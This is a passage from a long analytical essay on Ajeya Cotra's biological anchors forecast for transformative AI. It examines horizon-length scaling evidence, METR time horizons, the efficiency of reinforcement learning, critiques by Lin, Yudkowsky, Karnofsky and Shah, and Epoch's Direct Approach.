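I is intrinsic performance, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of interactions. An interaction is one action and the game's response. The other letters are fitted constants. As before, the best model size grows as compute to the power a, which here equals n / (m + n), and the data exponent is m / n.

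The team used three games, each at two difficulty settings, from Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. They also used a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task in which the system labels handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset.

| Task | a | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| MNIST digits | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
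| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Text (DeepMind, 2022) | 0.50 | 1 |

These exponents lie on both sides of Cotra's 0.8, and the team warned against taking them literally. Like Kaplan's team, they took measurements partway through long runs instead of doing a separate run for each budget. They thought careful enough measurement might show that a is 0.5 in every domain, but considered their own results inconclusive.

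The constants in front of the power laws differed by far more than measurement error could explain. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. According to the fitted equations, at the compute budget where the best Dota 2 model has 2 million parameters, the best language model would have about 160 million, so the Dota 2 model uses much more of its compute to train on additional experience. Hilton and colleagues suspected that longer horizons were the reason. Differences in the networks' computation per parameter could also contribute, but the team thought these could not explain the whole gap between Dota 2 and the digits.

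Later work has made such laws more dependable for prediction. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to small runs in StarPilot and another game, Craftax, and correctly predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. Cotra's three horizon bands cover a much wider range, a factor of a billion.

### Lengthening the horizon on purpose

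In the digit task, the agent sees a random digit, names it, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then another random digit appears. Nothing the agent does affects the digits that follow, so a sensible algorithm would evaluate each answer using only the reward for that answer.

Hilton and colleagues made the algorithm judge each answer by later rewards as well, multiplying their weight by a factor γ for every step of delay. They set

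γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

where h is the horizon in steps. When h is 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts. When h is 256, the highest value they tried, γ is about 0.992, so rewards for hundreds of later digits affect how the algorithm judges one answer.

The later rewards are pure noise here. If V is the variance of one reward, the variance of the noise is

(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × V = ¼ × (h + 1/h − 2) × V

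This is zero at a horizon of 1 and 63.5 × V at a horizon of 256. For long horizons it grows almost in proportion to h. An algorithm can average out noise by using more examples for each update, and twice the variance requires twice as many examples. But the updates are somewhat noisy even at a horizon of 1, because the agent sees only a sample of digits each time. The theory therefore predicts

interactions needed = A + B × h

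where A and B depend on the model and on how well it has to perform.

The team counted the interactions each model needed to label 99% of the digits correctly. The results closely followed a straight line, though less so for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the number of interactions fell as h rose, which the team attributed to poorly chosen training settings.

The constant A matters a great deal. The team's fitted equations give the compute budget at which a model with about a million parameters is the best choice:

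| Horizon h | Compute relative to h = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 4.8 |

Multiplying by the horizon, as Cotra does, would put 256 in the last row. A straight line through the first and last rows makes A about 66 times as large as B. If the line continued and each step lasted one second, a horizon of a year would multiply compute by about 500,000 instead of 30 million. The constant therefore lowers the long horizon estimate by a factor of about 66. On a log scale, that leaves most of the penalty in place, though for horizons of seconds or minutes the constant removes most of it.

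Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether A is small enough to ignore for any realistic task. Their theory also implies that a longer horizon should leave the scaling exponent a unchanged, but the measured value fell from 0.80 at a horizon of 1 to 0.66 at 256. They attributed the fall to large models not training for long enough at the longer horizons. If the fall is real, the data exponent rises from 0.25 to about 0.5, which would multiply the data requirement by roughly 100 when extrapolating from their models to one with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

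The experiment also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The agent never has to plan or discover a promising line of action, and it can learn each digit without having mastered anything else first. The researchers created the long horizon by handicapping the algorithm, while the task itself stayed short. They confirmed that delayed rewards make it harder to tell which action led to the reward, and that the extra training needed is eventually proportional to the delay.

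They speculated that a task's real horizon depends on how long rewards take to arrive for what the agent is currently learning. The horizon could then grow during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that use tools. It argues that developers should raise the permitted number of steps as the agent becomes more competent, rather than allow the maximum from the start.

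### Epoch's review

Cotra's formula assumes that the same exponent holds for every task and that a longer horizon only multiplies the compute. A researcher at Epoch AI examined the wider evidence on this hypothesis in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*.

The theoretical evidence was mildly favourable. Besides the learning theory Cotra started from, researchers have proved for single-layer networks that data should grow in proportion to model size. Other results show the loss falling at the same rate with data as with parameters, which also gives an exponent of 1. For reinforcement learning, theory implies that tasks with longer horizons need proportionally more samples because the updates become noisier, which is the explanation Hilton's team tested. But some theoretical analyses reach different conclusions, and many researchers doubt that classical learning theory applies to deep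 networks at all.

The reviewer did not think the scatter in the measured exponents refuted the assumption, because the most careful measurement, DeepMind's for text, gave an exponent of 1.

The conclusion, which the reviewer called weak, was that nobody could use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI. One reason was that horizons are hard to measure. The other was that developers can use much less compute by training on a related short task first, or by using a curriculum of gradually harder problems, so using the length of the final task as the horizon will overestimate the compute.

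The review suggests that the hypothesis might still work for each phase of training separately. A language model's pretraining has a horizon of one token, and the later phase in which people rate its answers has a longer one. A forecaster could estimate the compute for each phase and add the estimates. The reviewer had not tested this.

In the comments, a reader made a simpler argument for giving up on the method. The data exponent could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6, so the number of data points for a brain-sized model could be anywhere from about 10⁷ to 10²⁴, which the reader considered too wide a range for any forecast. The reviewer disagreed and assigned a probability of more than 50% to an exponent of 1. Even if the exponent were known, the horizon multiplier would still be unknown, and there were only two ways to find it.

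A developer could estimate a task's horizon length by fitting scaling laws to it, but this takes so much experimentation that perhaps only a handful of organisations could do it, and only for training methods that already exist. A forecaster could instead reason about how long the task's feedback loops are, which probably gives too high an estimate. For example, someone learning to run a company learns mostly from feedback loops much shorter than a year, but nobody knows how to break the job into those loops or how much each one matters.

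The reviewer thought Cotra's broad distribution over horizons was hard to improve on, but would shift it towards the short end because developers had often turned long problems into short ones. The reader agreed, and said they expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did in large part because long tasks might need less data.

If curricula and pretraining can change the required compute this much, H can't be determined from the task alone, because it also depends on the training method. Cotra allowed for this when she listed ways to shorten the horizon.

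### How much pretraining could save

The systems in Hilton's experiments learned from scratch. The team estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match what an infinitely wide network would learn from 5 billion interactions. By that estimate, the network needs 100 to 1,000 times more experience than the person. The team expected the gap to be smaller for a model that had already learned something useful elsewhere.

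One commenter on Cotra's work tried to work out how much pretraining would save on a long task. The starting point was *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a 2021 OpenAI paper about models that first trained on ordinary text and then on computer code. Its rule, for P parameters, is

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × P^0.38

D_F is the amount of code the model trains on. D_T is the extra code that a model without pretraining would have needed to do as well.

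Suppose a transformative task has a horizon 10⁷ times longer than next-word prediction, and a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 10¹³ data points to learn it. If training the model on 10¹³ next-word predictions takes M compute, training it from scratch on the long task takes 10⁷ × M.

The alternative is to make the model c times larger, pretrain it on the short task, and do only a little training on the long one. With a data exponent of 0.8, pretraining costs c^1.8 × M. For pretraining to supply nearly all of the 10¹³ data points, D_T has to be about 10¹³, and solving the rule for D_F gives 7.74 × 10¹⁷ × c^−2.1. The commenter put the total at

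M × (c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10¹¹ × c^−2.1)

The lowest value, about 600,000 × M, occurs when the model is 1,163 times larger. Pretraining would therefore reduce the compute needed about 16-fold, roughly what the commenter had expected.

That total omits a cost. A model c times larger also performs c times as much computation on every long data point, so the last exponent should be −1.1 instead of −2.1. The best model is then about 10,000 times larger and costs between 4 and 5 × 10⁷ × M, several times more than training from scratch. Pretraining a model of the original size would save only about an eighth. (Both versions ignore the fact that a larger model may need somewhat less data to perform equally well, which would help a little.)

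Neither answer deserves much trust. The calculation assumes that the constants for moving from English text to code also describe moving from text to tasks lasting months, and that they hold for models far larger than anyone had tested. The commenter called the first assumption "very questionable" and warned that other values could change the conclusion completely. Even a small change in the exponent 0.18 greatly changes the result, because solving for D_F means dividing by it. So the rule gives no good reason to either expect or rule out that pretraining would remove the extra compute a long horizon requires.

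### Dense feedback

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and artificial networks, doubted that horizon length was a real quantity. He argued that if it were, researchers would already have seen its effects and included it in their scaling laws, so Cotra needed to give strong evidence that it helps predict training compute.

He considered two charitable readings of H. It might measure how rarely a reinforcement learning system gets rewards, but neither brains nor advanced networks depend on rare rewards, because they learn constantly by predicting what they will see or read next. Or it might measure the compute needed for meta-learning, but developers can leave meta-learning out and would use it only if it sped up progress.

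Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he gave no weight to an appeal to what machine learning papers contained, and asked for an argument about the question itself. He was more interested in another of Cannell's points, that artificial networks already see as well as primates do. Kokotajlo thought it would be strong evidence for earlier transformative AI if Cannell could show with numbers that Cotra's method would have predicted a much later date for this. Cannell also summarized evidence that vision networks and the visual cortex work similarly.

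The digit experiment answers the complaint about the missing papers, since it shows that a longer horizon measurably increases the compute needed for training. Cannell's point about dense feedback is harder to dismiss. A model that predicts every next word of a company's records gets millions of corrections for each year of business, but these teach it what usually happens next, not which decision would have been best. The people Cotra interviewed in 2020 disagreed about whether learning the first would teach a model most of the second.

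Cotra moved towards shorter horizons in her 2022 update, partly because she thought meta-learning, or learning new skills efficiently, might be unnecessary. Meta-learning had been her main example of an ability that might need a long horizon. She also pictured a lower bar for transformative AI, a model that could take over much of the work of AI research. Programs and small experiments return results quickly, so a model could learn a good deal of that work from short feedback loops. For these and other reasons, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

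### METR's time horizon

By 2026 the most widely quoted "horizon" in AI was METR's 50% time horizon, which differs from the biological anchors report's horizon length. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then fits a curve to each model's results that predicts the probability of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%.

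That figure does not indicate how large H is. Two models could both complete four-hour tasks half the time, and so have the same METR figure, even if one had practised on a million such tasks and the other on none. The average length of their data points would then differ greatly.

The horizons METR measures have grown fast. In December 2025, METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

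METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

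In January 2026 METR published a list of the measure's limits, written by one of the main researchers behind it:

- The time horizon is not the length of time a model can run unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people.
- It is imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- It differs between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using it, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.
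- The tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to grade by computer. Most work that takes people months involves other people, and METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction.
- A horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

Measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks. In early 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time.

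Outside analysts have found the growth rate of METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in those human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

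Results inside companies look less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

### What week-long tasks imply about H

For checkable software work, H is far shorter than the task. Models complete some tasks that last a working week, which is 144,000 seconds and well inside Cotra's medium band. If every data point were as long as the task, a model of GPT-3's size, with as many data points as GPT-3 had tokens, would have to practise 3 × 10¹¹ week-long tasks. That is 12 trillion hours, or about nine months of full-time work by everyone alive. No developer has trained a model on anything like that much practice on long tasks.

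Cotra would not have found this absurd, since she expected routine coding to be possible with short horizons. The harder question is whether skill at short tasks extends to long ones with little extra training. One commenter on her report argued some years ago that impressive results on short tasks could not show whether Cotra had the horizons right, because she expected those results anyway. Better evidence would be models progressing from short tasks to longer ones, such as from single steps of reasoning to long chains of them, with surprisingly little extra training. The commenter admitted that this would be hard to judge, because Cotra had not said in the report how much of this progress to expect.

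The jump from minutes to days within a few years is weaker evidence of that kind than it looks, for two reasons. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks and rarely publish how many tasks they use, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came without extra training. Software tasks also give a model plenty of feedback along the way. A programmer who works on one problem for a week may run the code hundreds of times and see an error message within seconds of each mistake. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues more broadly that developers can train on any task a computer can grade, so benchmarks tend to measure the skills that current models are best at.

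METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

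This pattern fits Cotra's definition of H, which counts scarce and biased feedback as well as delay. It gives less support to her habit of setting H by task length. Scoring an argument can be quick, so a lack of clear right answers explains that failure better than a long wait for results does.

### The price of a long episode

Judgement aside, reinforcement learning on long tasks still takes a lot of compute, because a model that learns only whether it passed or failed gets at most one bit of information from each attempt, however long the attempt took. A working week at human reading speed is about 500,000 tokens, and next-word prediction would give the model a correction for each one.

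In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that moving from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The loss grows as episodes lengthen, because each episode takes more computation but still provides only a single bit of information.

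An attempt gives a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it gives about 0.08 bits on average, because the model nearly always fails and learns little from failing again. Long tasks usually start with low success rates. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the attempt, it completes a 100-step task about once in three tries and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000. Without a curriculum or some credit for partial success, the compute needed to learn a task ten times longer could therefore rise much more than tenfold. Hilton's digit task could not show this effect because every answer earned its own reward.

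A bit of information about whether an episode succeeded may be more useful than a bit about the next word, because most information about the next word concerns unimportant details. A model already trained on most of what people have written may also have little left to learn from reinforcement learning. So the fall in information limits how fast a model can learn from long episodes, but it doesn't show how much the model still has to learn.

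The trend in METR's data gives a rough test. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer can multiply that share quickly while it is small, but not once it is most of the budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which still implies tenfold growth a year.

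Treating each training phase separately, as Epoch suggests, shows how this use of compute affects H. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 30 trillion tokens and then uses the same amount of compute again on week-long episodes. The second phase covers about 60 million episodes. Half of all the compute goes to very long tasks, but they make up only one data point in 500,000, and the average data point is about 0.6 subjective seconds long, which is below the bottom of Cotra's short band. If 1% of the data points had to be week-long tasks instead, the second phase would need about 5,000 times as much compute as pretraining.

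No developer can have spent 5,000 times its pretraining budget in this way, so the share needed for the software skills METR measures is evidently far below 1%. Nobody has yet measured the share for work that takes months to show results and offers few checks along the way, such as deciding which line of research to pursue.

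## Whether laws fitted to text prediction apply to a transformative model

Cotra's data rule comes mainly from experiments on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. She applies it to a model 200,000 times larger, learning tasks that nobody had trained a model to do. Her estimate is right only if the rule holds at that size and for those tasks, and if a brain-sized model trained on the amount of data given by the rule turns out to be transformative. Scaling laws don't cover the second condition because they predict loss, and nobody in 2020 knew what loss a transformative model would have to reach.

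The main critics of this inference would have objected even if the exponent had been exactly right.

### Whether the methods of 2020 were enough

In an April 2022 review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin argued that a model built with existing methods might not become transformative at any size, because the brain's design may include a "special sauce" that those methods cannot produce. A scaling law could then accurately describe the loss of ever larger networks even though no amount of compute would make them transformative.

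Lin's technical argument was about feedforward networks, the simplest kind. A theorem shows that a large enough feedforward network can approximate practically any function, and some people took this as evidence that deep learning could lead to transformative AI. Lin replied that training finds only some of the functions a network could represent. Drawing on recent theoretical work, she argued that training such a network is roughly equivalent to fitting a linear model to a very rich set of features. For instance, a network that learns to add small numbers will fail on sums with more digits than it has seen, even though a network that adds correctly would be simple to describe. Cotra had been more hopeful about this.

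A commenter asked why Lin's argument should apply to transformers or to networks with memory. Lin agreed that she had no clear-cut argument against those designs. She had wanted to show that the theorem was poor evidence for deep learning, and to give an example of how one might prove limits on an architecture. Her argument leaves open whether a transformer could become transformative.

She also doubted that evolution's computation was a safe upper limit. To repeat evolution's search, researchers would have to choose a space of possible designs. That space might leave out the design that works, or be so large that they never find it, even with more compute than evolution used.

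Daniel Kokotajlo thought the critique was important but disagreed with it. As he understood the dispute, Lin put the probability of such a missing ingredient at about 50% and Cotra put it at 10%. He thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI and what people know about the brain. He suspected they had different intuitions. Lin accepted this description and said it supported one of her main points. She argued that this number may dominate the forecast as long as everyone can choose it freely, and that someone who thinks it is high may not be persuaded by the rest of the calculation. She wanted more research on how to estimate it.

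Cotra's own figures show how much the choice matters. She gives 10% to the possibility that none of her anchors is enough and treats this as no TAI this century. Suppose one changes that weight and adjusts the others in proportion:

| Probability that no anchor is enough | TAI before 2050 | TAI before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 82% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 47% | 78% |
| 50% (Lin, as Kokotajlo describes her view) | 26% | 43% |

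At 50%, the forecast has no median date this century, whereas a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only a few years. Lin was right that this percentage can affect the forecast more than the calculation does, though agreeing with Cotra rather than Kokotajlo makes little difference.

Later progress makes 50% hard to defend. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. The largest change since 2020 came in about 2024, when developers began having models do more computation before answering. Networks descended from those of 2020 now complete some software tasks that take a person a week. An ability they still lack could depend on a missing ingredient, but they lack fewer abilities than networks did when Lin wrote.

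### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected to basing forecasts on the brain at all. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary conversation with forecasters from several decades, including Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that in about 2010 supercomputers would reach that speed and AI would match people. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AI still did not match people.

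Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. He could not have known that AI would rely on networks that take vastly more computation to train than to run. Cotra accounted for training computation, but Yudkowsky thinks she made the same kind of mistake, because the first successful design may not use computation in the way she assumes.

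Yudkowsky compares the report's method to a forecast based on energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. People know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the comparison is useless. He thinks comparing computation looks more sensible only because people know so little about how brains, or future AIs, use it.

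He points out that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in that time, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but a slow parallel machine generally can't do the reverse. Some tasks that take the brain a great deal of computation should therefore take much less on a chip.

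Holden Karnofsky answered the energy comparison in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors*. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for computation and no better measure were available. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power for computing, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

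The scaling laws provide much of the reason to prefer FLOP to watts, because they show that more computation reliably improves a certain class of networks. But they don't show how much network computation is equivalent to a given amount of brain computation. For that, Cotra had only rough comparisons, such as the one between AlphaStar and a bee.

### A limit on the date

Karnofsky's main defence, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, is that Cotra never assumed developers would build TAI in the way she describes. She wrote that by the time one way of building it is affordable, somebody may well have built it that way or a cheaper way. On this reading, her calculation estimates a date by which TAI is likely to have arrived, whatever method produces it.

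Karnofsky thought it almost certain that TAI would not come from a single huge run of trial and error on long tasks. He still used the report to support rough probabilities of TAI of at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. By 2060, he argued, developers would be able to afford extremely large training runs, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would have found it hard to understand anyone who put the 2060 figure below 25% or above 75%.

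Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He argued that a method that uses a lot of compute sets an upper limit on the compute needed only if it works, and he doubted this one did. He suspected a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design would probably succeed, especially with decades of further innovation.

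In the discussion that followed, Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range of compute within which adding more helps a lot, and beyond which the returns fall steeply. On this view, new algorithms matter largely because they extend the range. Paul Christiano's figures for computer chess are consistent with this. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, but adding hardware to old software basically cannot bring it up to the standard of 2015. Measurements of the old programs taken only within their useful range would have shown steady improvement, with no sign of where it would end.

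Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that Xu's model, if correct, would justify using the brain as an upper limit. If researchers always find a good algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available, they should match the brain by the time they have as much compute as the brain uses, or earlier if evolution's algorithm was poor. But she found it suspicious that a smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

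Models have improved well beyond GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky on this point. The test is imperfect because developers added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, and nobody has trained a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. But Yudkowsky expected improvement to stop near GPT-4's level even at that size, and much smaller models have passed that level.

Yudkowsky named mixture-of-experts models as the kind of change that could upset Cotra's calculation, although he doubted they would prove useful. They became standard, and they broke the link she had assumed between computation and parameter count. Astral Codex Ten also considers his broader argument for earlier dates basically right. He expected AI to arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better in the meantime.

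Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent from Open Philanthropy points out a weakness in his position. If the brute-force method might not work at all, Cotra's estimate could be too low, so he cannot also say that it is predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He replies that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates, and that he has other reasons for thinking Cotra's dates are too late.

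Karnofsky's defence also has a drawback. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate, because she thought obstacles other than compute could offset the chance of a route that needed less compute. An upper limit requires more cautious inputs. With a data exponent of 1, 20 data points per parameter and a horizon of one year, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁹ FLOP, 20 times her median for the long horizon anchor. A limit that high is easier to defend but much less useful for predicting when TAI will arrive.

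### Training a brain in one lifetime

Another response is to keep the brain as a reference point but stop treating it as an ordinary network that needs hundreds of trillions of data points. Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, starts from the fact that a brain has to learn within one organism's life. He combines parts of several anchors, including the number of synapses and the computation they perform, into a two-stage model in which an individual learns during its lifetime and a slower process, running over many lifetimes, adjusts the settings that govern this learning.

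At Cotra's central F of 10¹⁶, a lifetime of 10⁹ seconds takes roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Her short horizon median of 10³¹ would then cover a million lifetimes, her genome median of 3 × 10³³ would cover 300 million, and her evolution median of 10⁴¹ would cover 10¹⁶. The main unknown becomes how many lifetimes the outer stage needs. A scaling law for text can't be used to estimate that number, because it describes how to train a network's parameters, while the outer stage trains the learning process itself. Cotra's genome anchor comes closest to estimating it, but she uses the text-based rule there too.

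Rohin Shah discussed using a scaling law for artificial networks to check whether the brain gets enough data for its size, rather than to estimate how much data a brain-sized network needs. If the brain gets far too little, a smaller network trained on more data might match it with much less compute, and TAI could come sooner.

Shah saw a reason to expect this. For a developer who counts only training compute, doubling the data adds as much compute as doubling the model. An animal that takes twice as long to grow up is much more likely to die before it reproduces, while one with a brain twice as large needs more food. If the longer childhood is the greater disadvantage, evolution would have favoured large brains with little training.

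At DeepMind's ratio of 20 data points per parameter, a brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ data points. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 32, so at one data point per second, the brain would get 2 million to 20 million times too few. Even someone who read 3.5 words a second without ever sleeping would get 3.5 × 10⁹ data points, at least half a million times too few.

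Applied literally, the law has the strange implication that a person would be at roughly the level of GPT-2, because the lack of data would waste almost all of the brain's size. Under the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a network with 10¹⁵ parameters trained on 3.5 × 10⁹ tokens would have the same loss as a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens.

Comparing total compute leads to a similar problem. At DeepMind's ratio of tokens to parameters, the 10²⁴ FLOP a brain performs in its first 32 years would train a model with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. That model would be only slightly larger than Chinchilla, which did not come close to human ability in 2022, as it should have if brains and networks followed the same law.

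Shah had already given the main counterargument, which is that brains may have better learning algorithms and therefore a better scaling law. Brains may also start with knowledge from evolution that a network has to learn from data. Or the unit of data may be wrong, since the brain gets roughly enough data if each bit of sensory input counts as a data point, as in one of Kokotajlo's calculations.

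Cotra's formula requires only that a network of similar size to the brain obeys the scaling law for artificial networks, not that the brain does. But she chose that size because a brain of that size is enough for a person. If the brain learns far more from each second of experience, it is unclear why a network should need the same number of parameters. By DeepMind's ratio, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would train on as many tokens as a person could read in about 1.7 million lifetimes. The comparison with the brain cannot show whether this network would end up far more capable than TAI requires or would need all that training to make up for a worse way of learning.

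### Keeping the scaling law and dropping the brain

Cotra considered extrapolating AI performance directly, but rejected this because she could not see which measure of performance to use. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed measuring how much of a model's writing an expert has to read before telling it apart from human work. Their method, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, does not use the brain's size.

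The method relies on the principle that "indistinguishability implies competence". Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average to tell a program from a human grandmaster. Most games end sooner than that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. The principle does not work in reverse, because a program can play brilliantly in a way that is obviously not human. The method therefore estimates an amount of compute that would be enough, and a competent model might need much less.

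The calculation starts from DeepMind's formula for the loss, in which E is the part that no model can remove. If E really equals the unpredictability of human text, the remainder, L − E, is the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence. One time in ten the evidence leads to the wrong answer, so the average is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. The expected length of text is then

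k = 1.76 × s / (L − E)

Here, s is a "slowdown" factor that accounts for human judges noticing only part of the evidence. If s is 50, a person needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge.

In DeepMind's original fit, Chinchilla's loss exceeds the irreducible minimum (L − E) by about 0.25. At that gap, an ideal judge could distinguish its text from human text after about seven tokens. A person with a slowdown of 50 would need 50 times as many, or about 350. A model that wrote convincing scientific papers would have to pass as human for thousands of tokens, so its L − E would have to be far smaller.

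Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch staff to estimate both unknowns. The combined answers gave a range of about 10 to 290 for s and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length needed for transformative work, with a 15% chance of a value below each range and a 15% chance of one above it. The table uses a middle value of about 53 for s. It compares DeepMind's original fit, which the Direct Approach used, with the corrected fit that Besiroglu helped produce a year later.

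| Length the model must sustain | Training FLOP, original fit | Training FLOP, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,100 tokens | 4.5 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 21,000 tokens | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³² |
| 142,000 tokens | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁷ |

Barnett's own central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, with 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper bound. That overlaps with most of Cotra's range. In the middle row, the best model has 2 to 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters, about ten times Cotra's figure, although no part of the calculation is based on the brain. This is weak support for her estimate, because the answer is very sensitive to the inputs. With the original fit, doubling the length of text multiplies the compute by about 90. Correcting the fit lowers the middle estimate by a factor of about 400.

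Barnett and Besiroglu complained that Cotra's distribution for training compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but combining their own ranges for s and k gives a distribution whose middle 90% covers about 23. It also gives roughly a 7% chance that 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute used in the largest training runs at the time, would have been enough. Like Cotra, they then lowered the probability of amounts that developers had already tried.

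Their other, stronger complaint is that the biological anchors forecast only human-level AI, so nobody can check them against earlier milestones. The Direct Approach makes predictions that researchers could test long before TAI. One proposed experiment would measure s by showing volunteers a text word by word and rewarding them for deciding quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. Researchers could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare its predictions with the compute that systems actually needed. Nobody had run these tests when Barnett and Besiroglu published the method.

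The method still depends heavily on extrapolating a law fitted to text, and it requires that law to be very precise. The middle row of the table requires an L − E of about 0.0045, about 55 times lower than Chinchilla's. The two fits put E at 1.69 and 1.82, a difference nearly 30 times as large as the required L − E. If a design can never get closer than 0.01 to the true unpredictability of text, a judge with a slowdown of 53 will detect it after about 9,400 tokens, however large the model is. Barnett agreed with a commenter that real models probably would have this limitation, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

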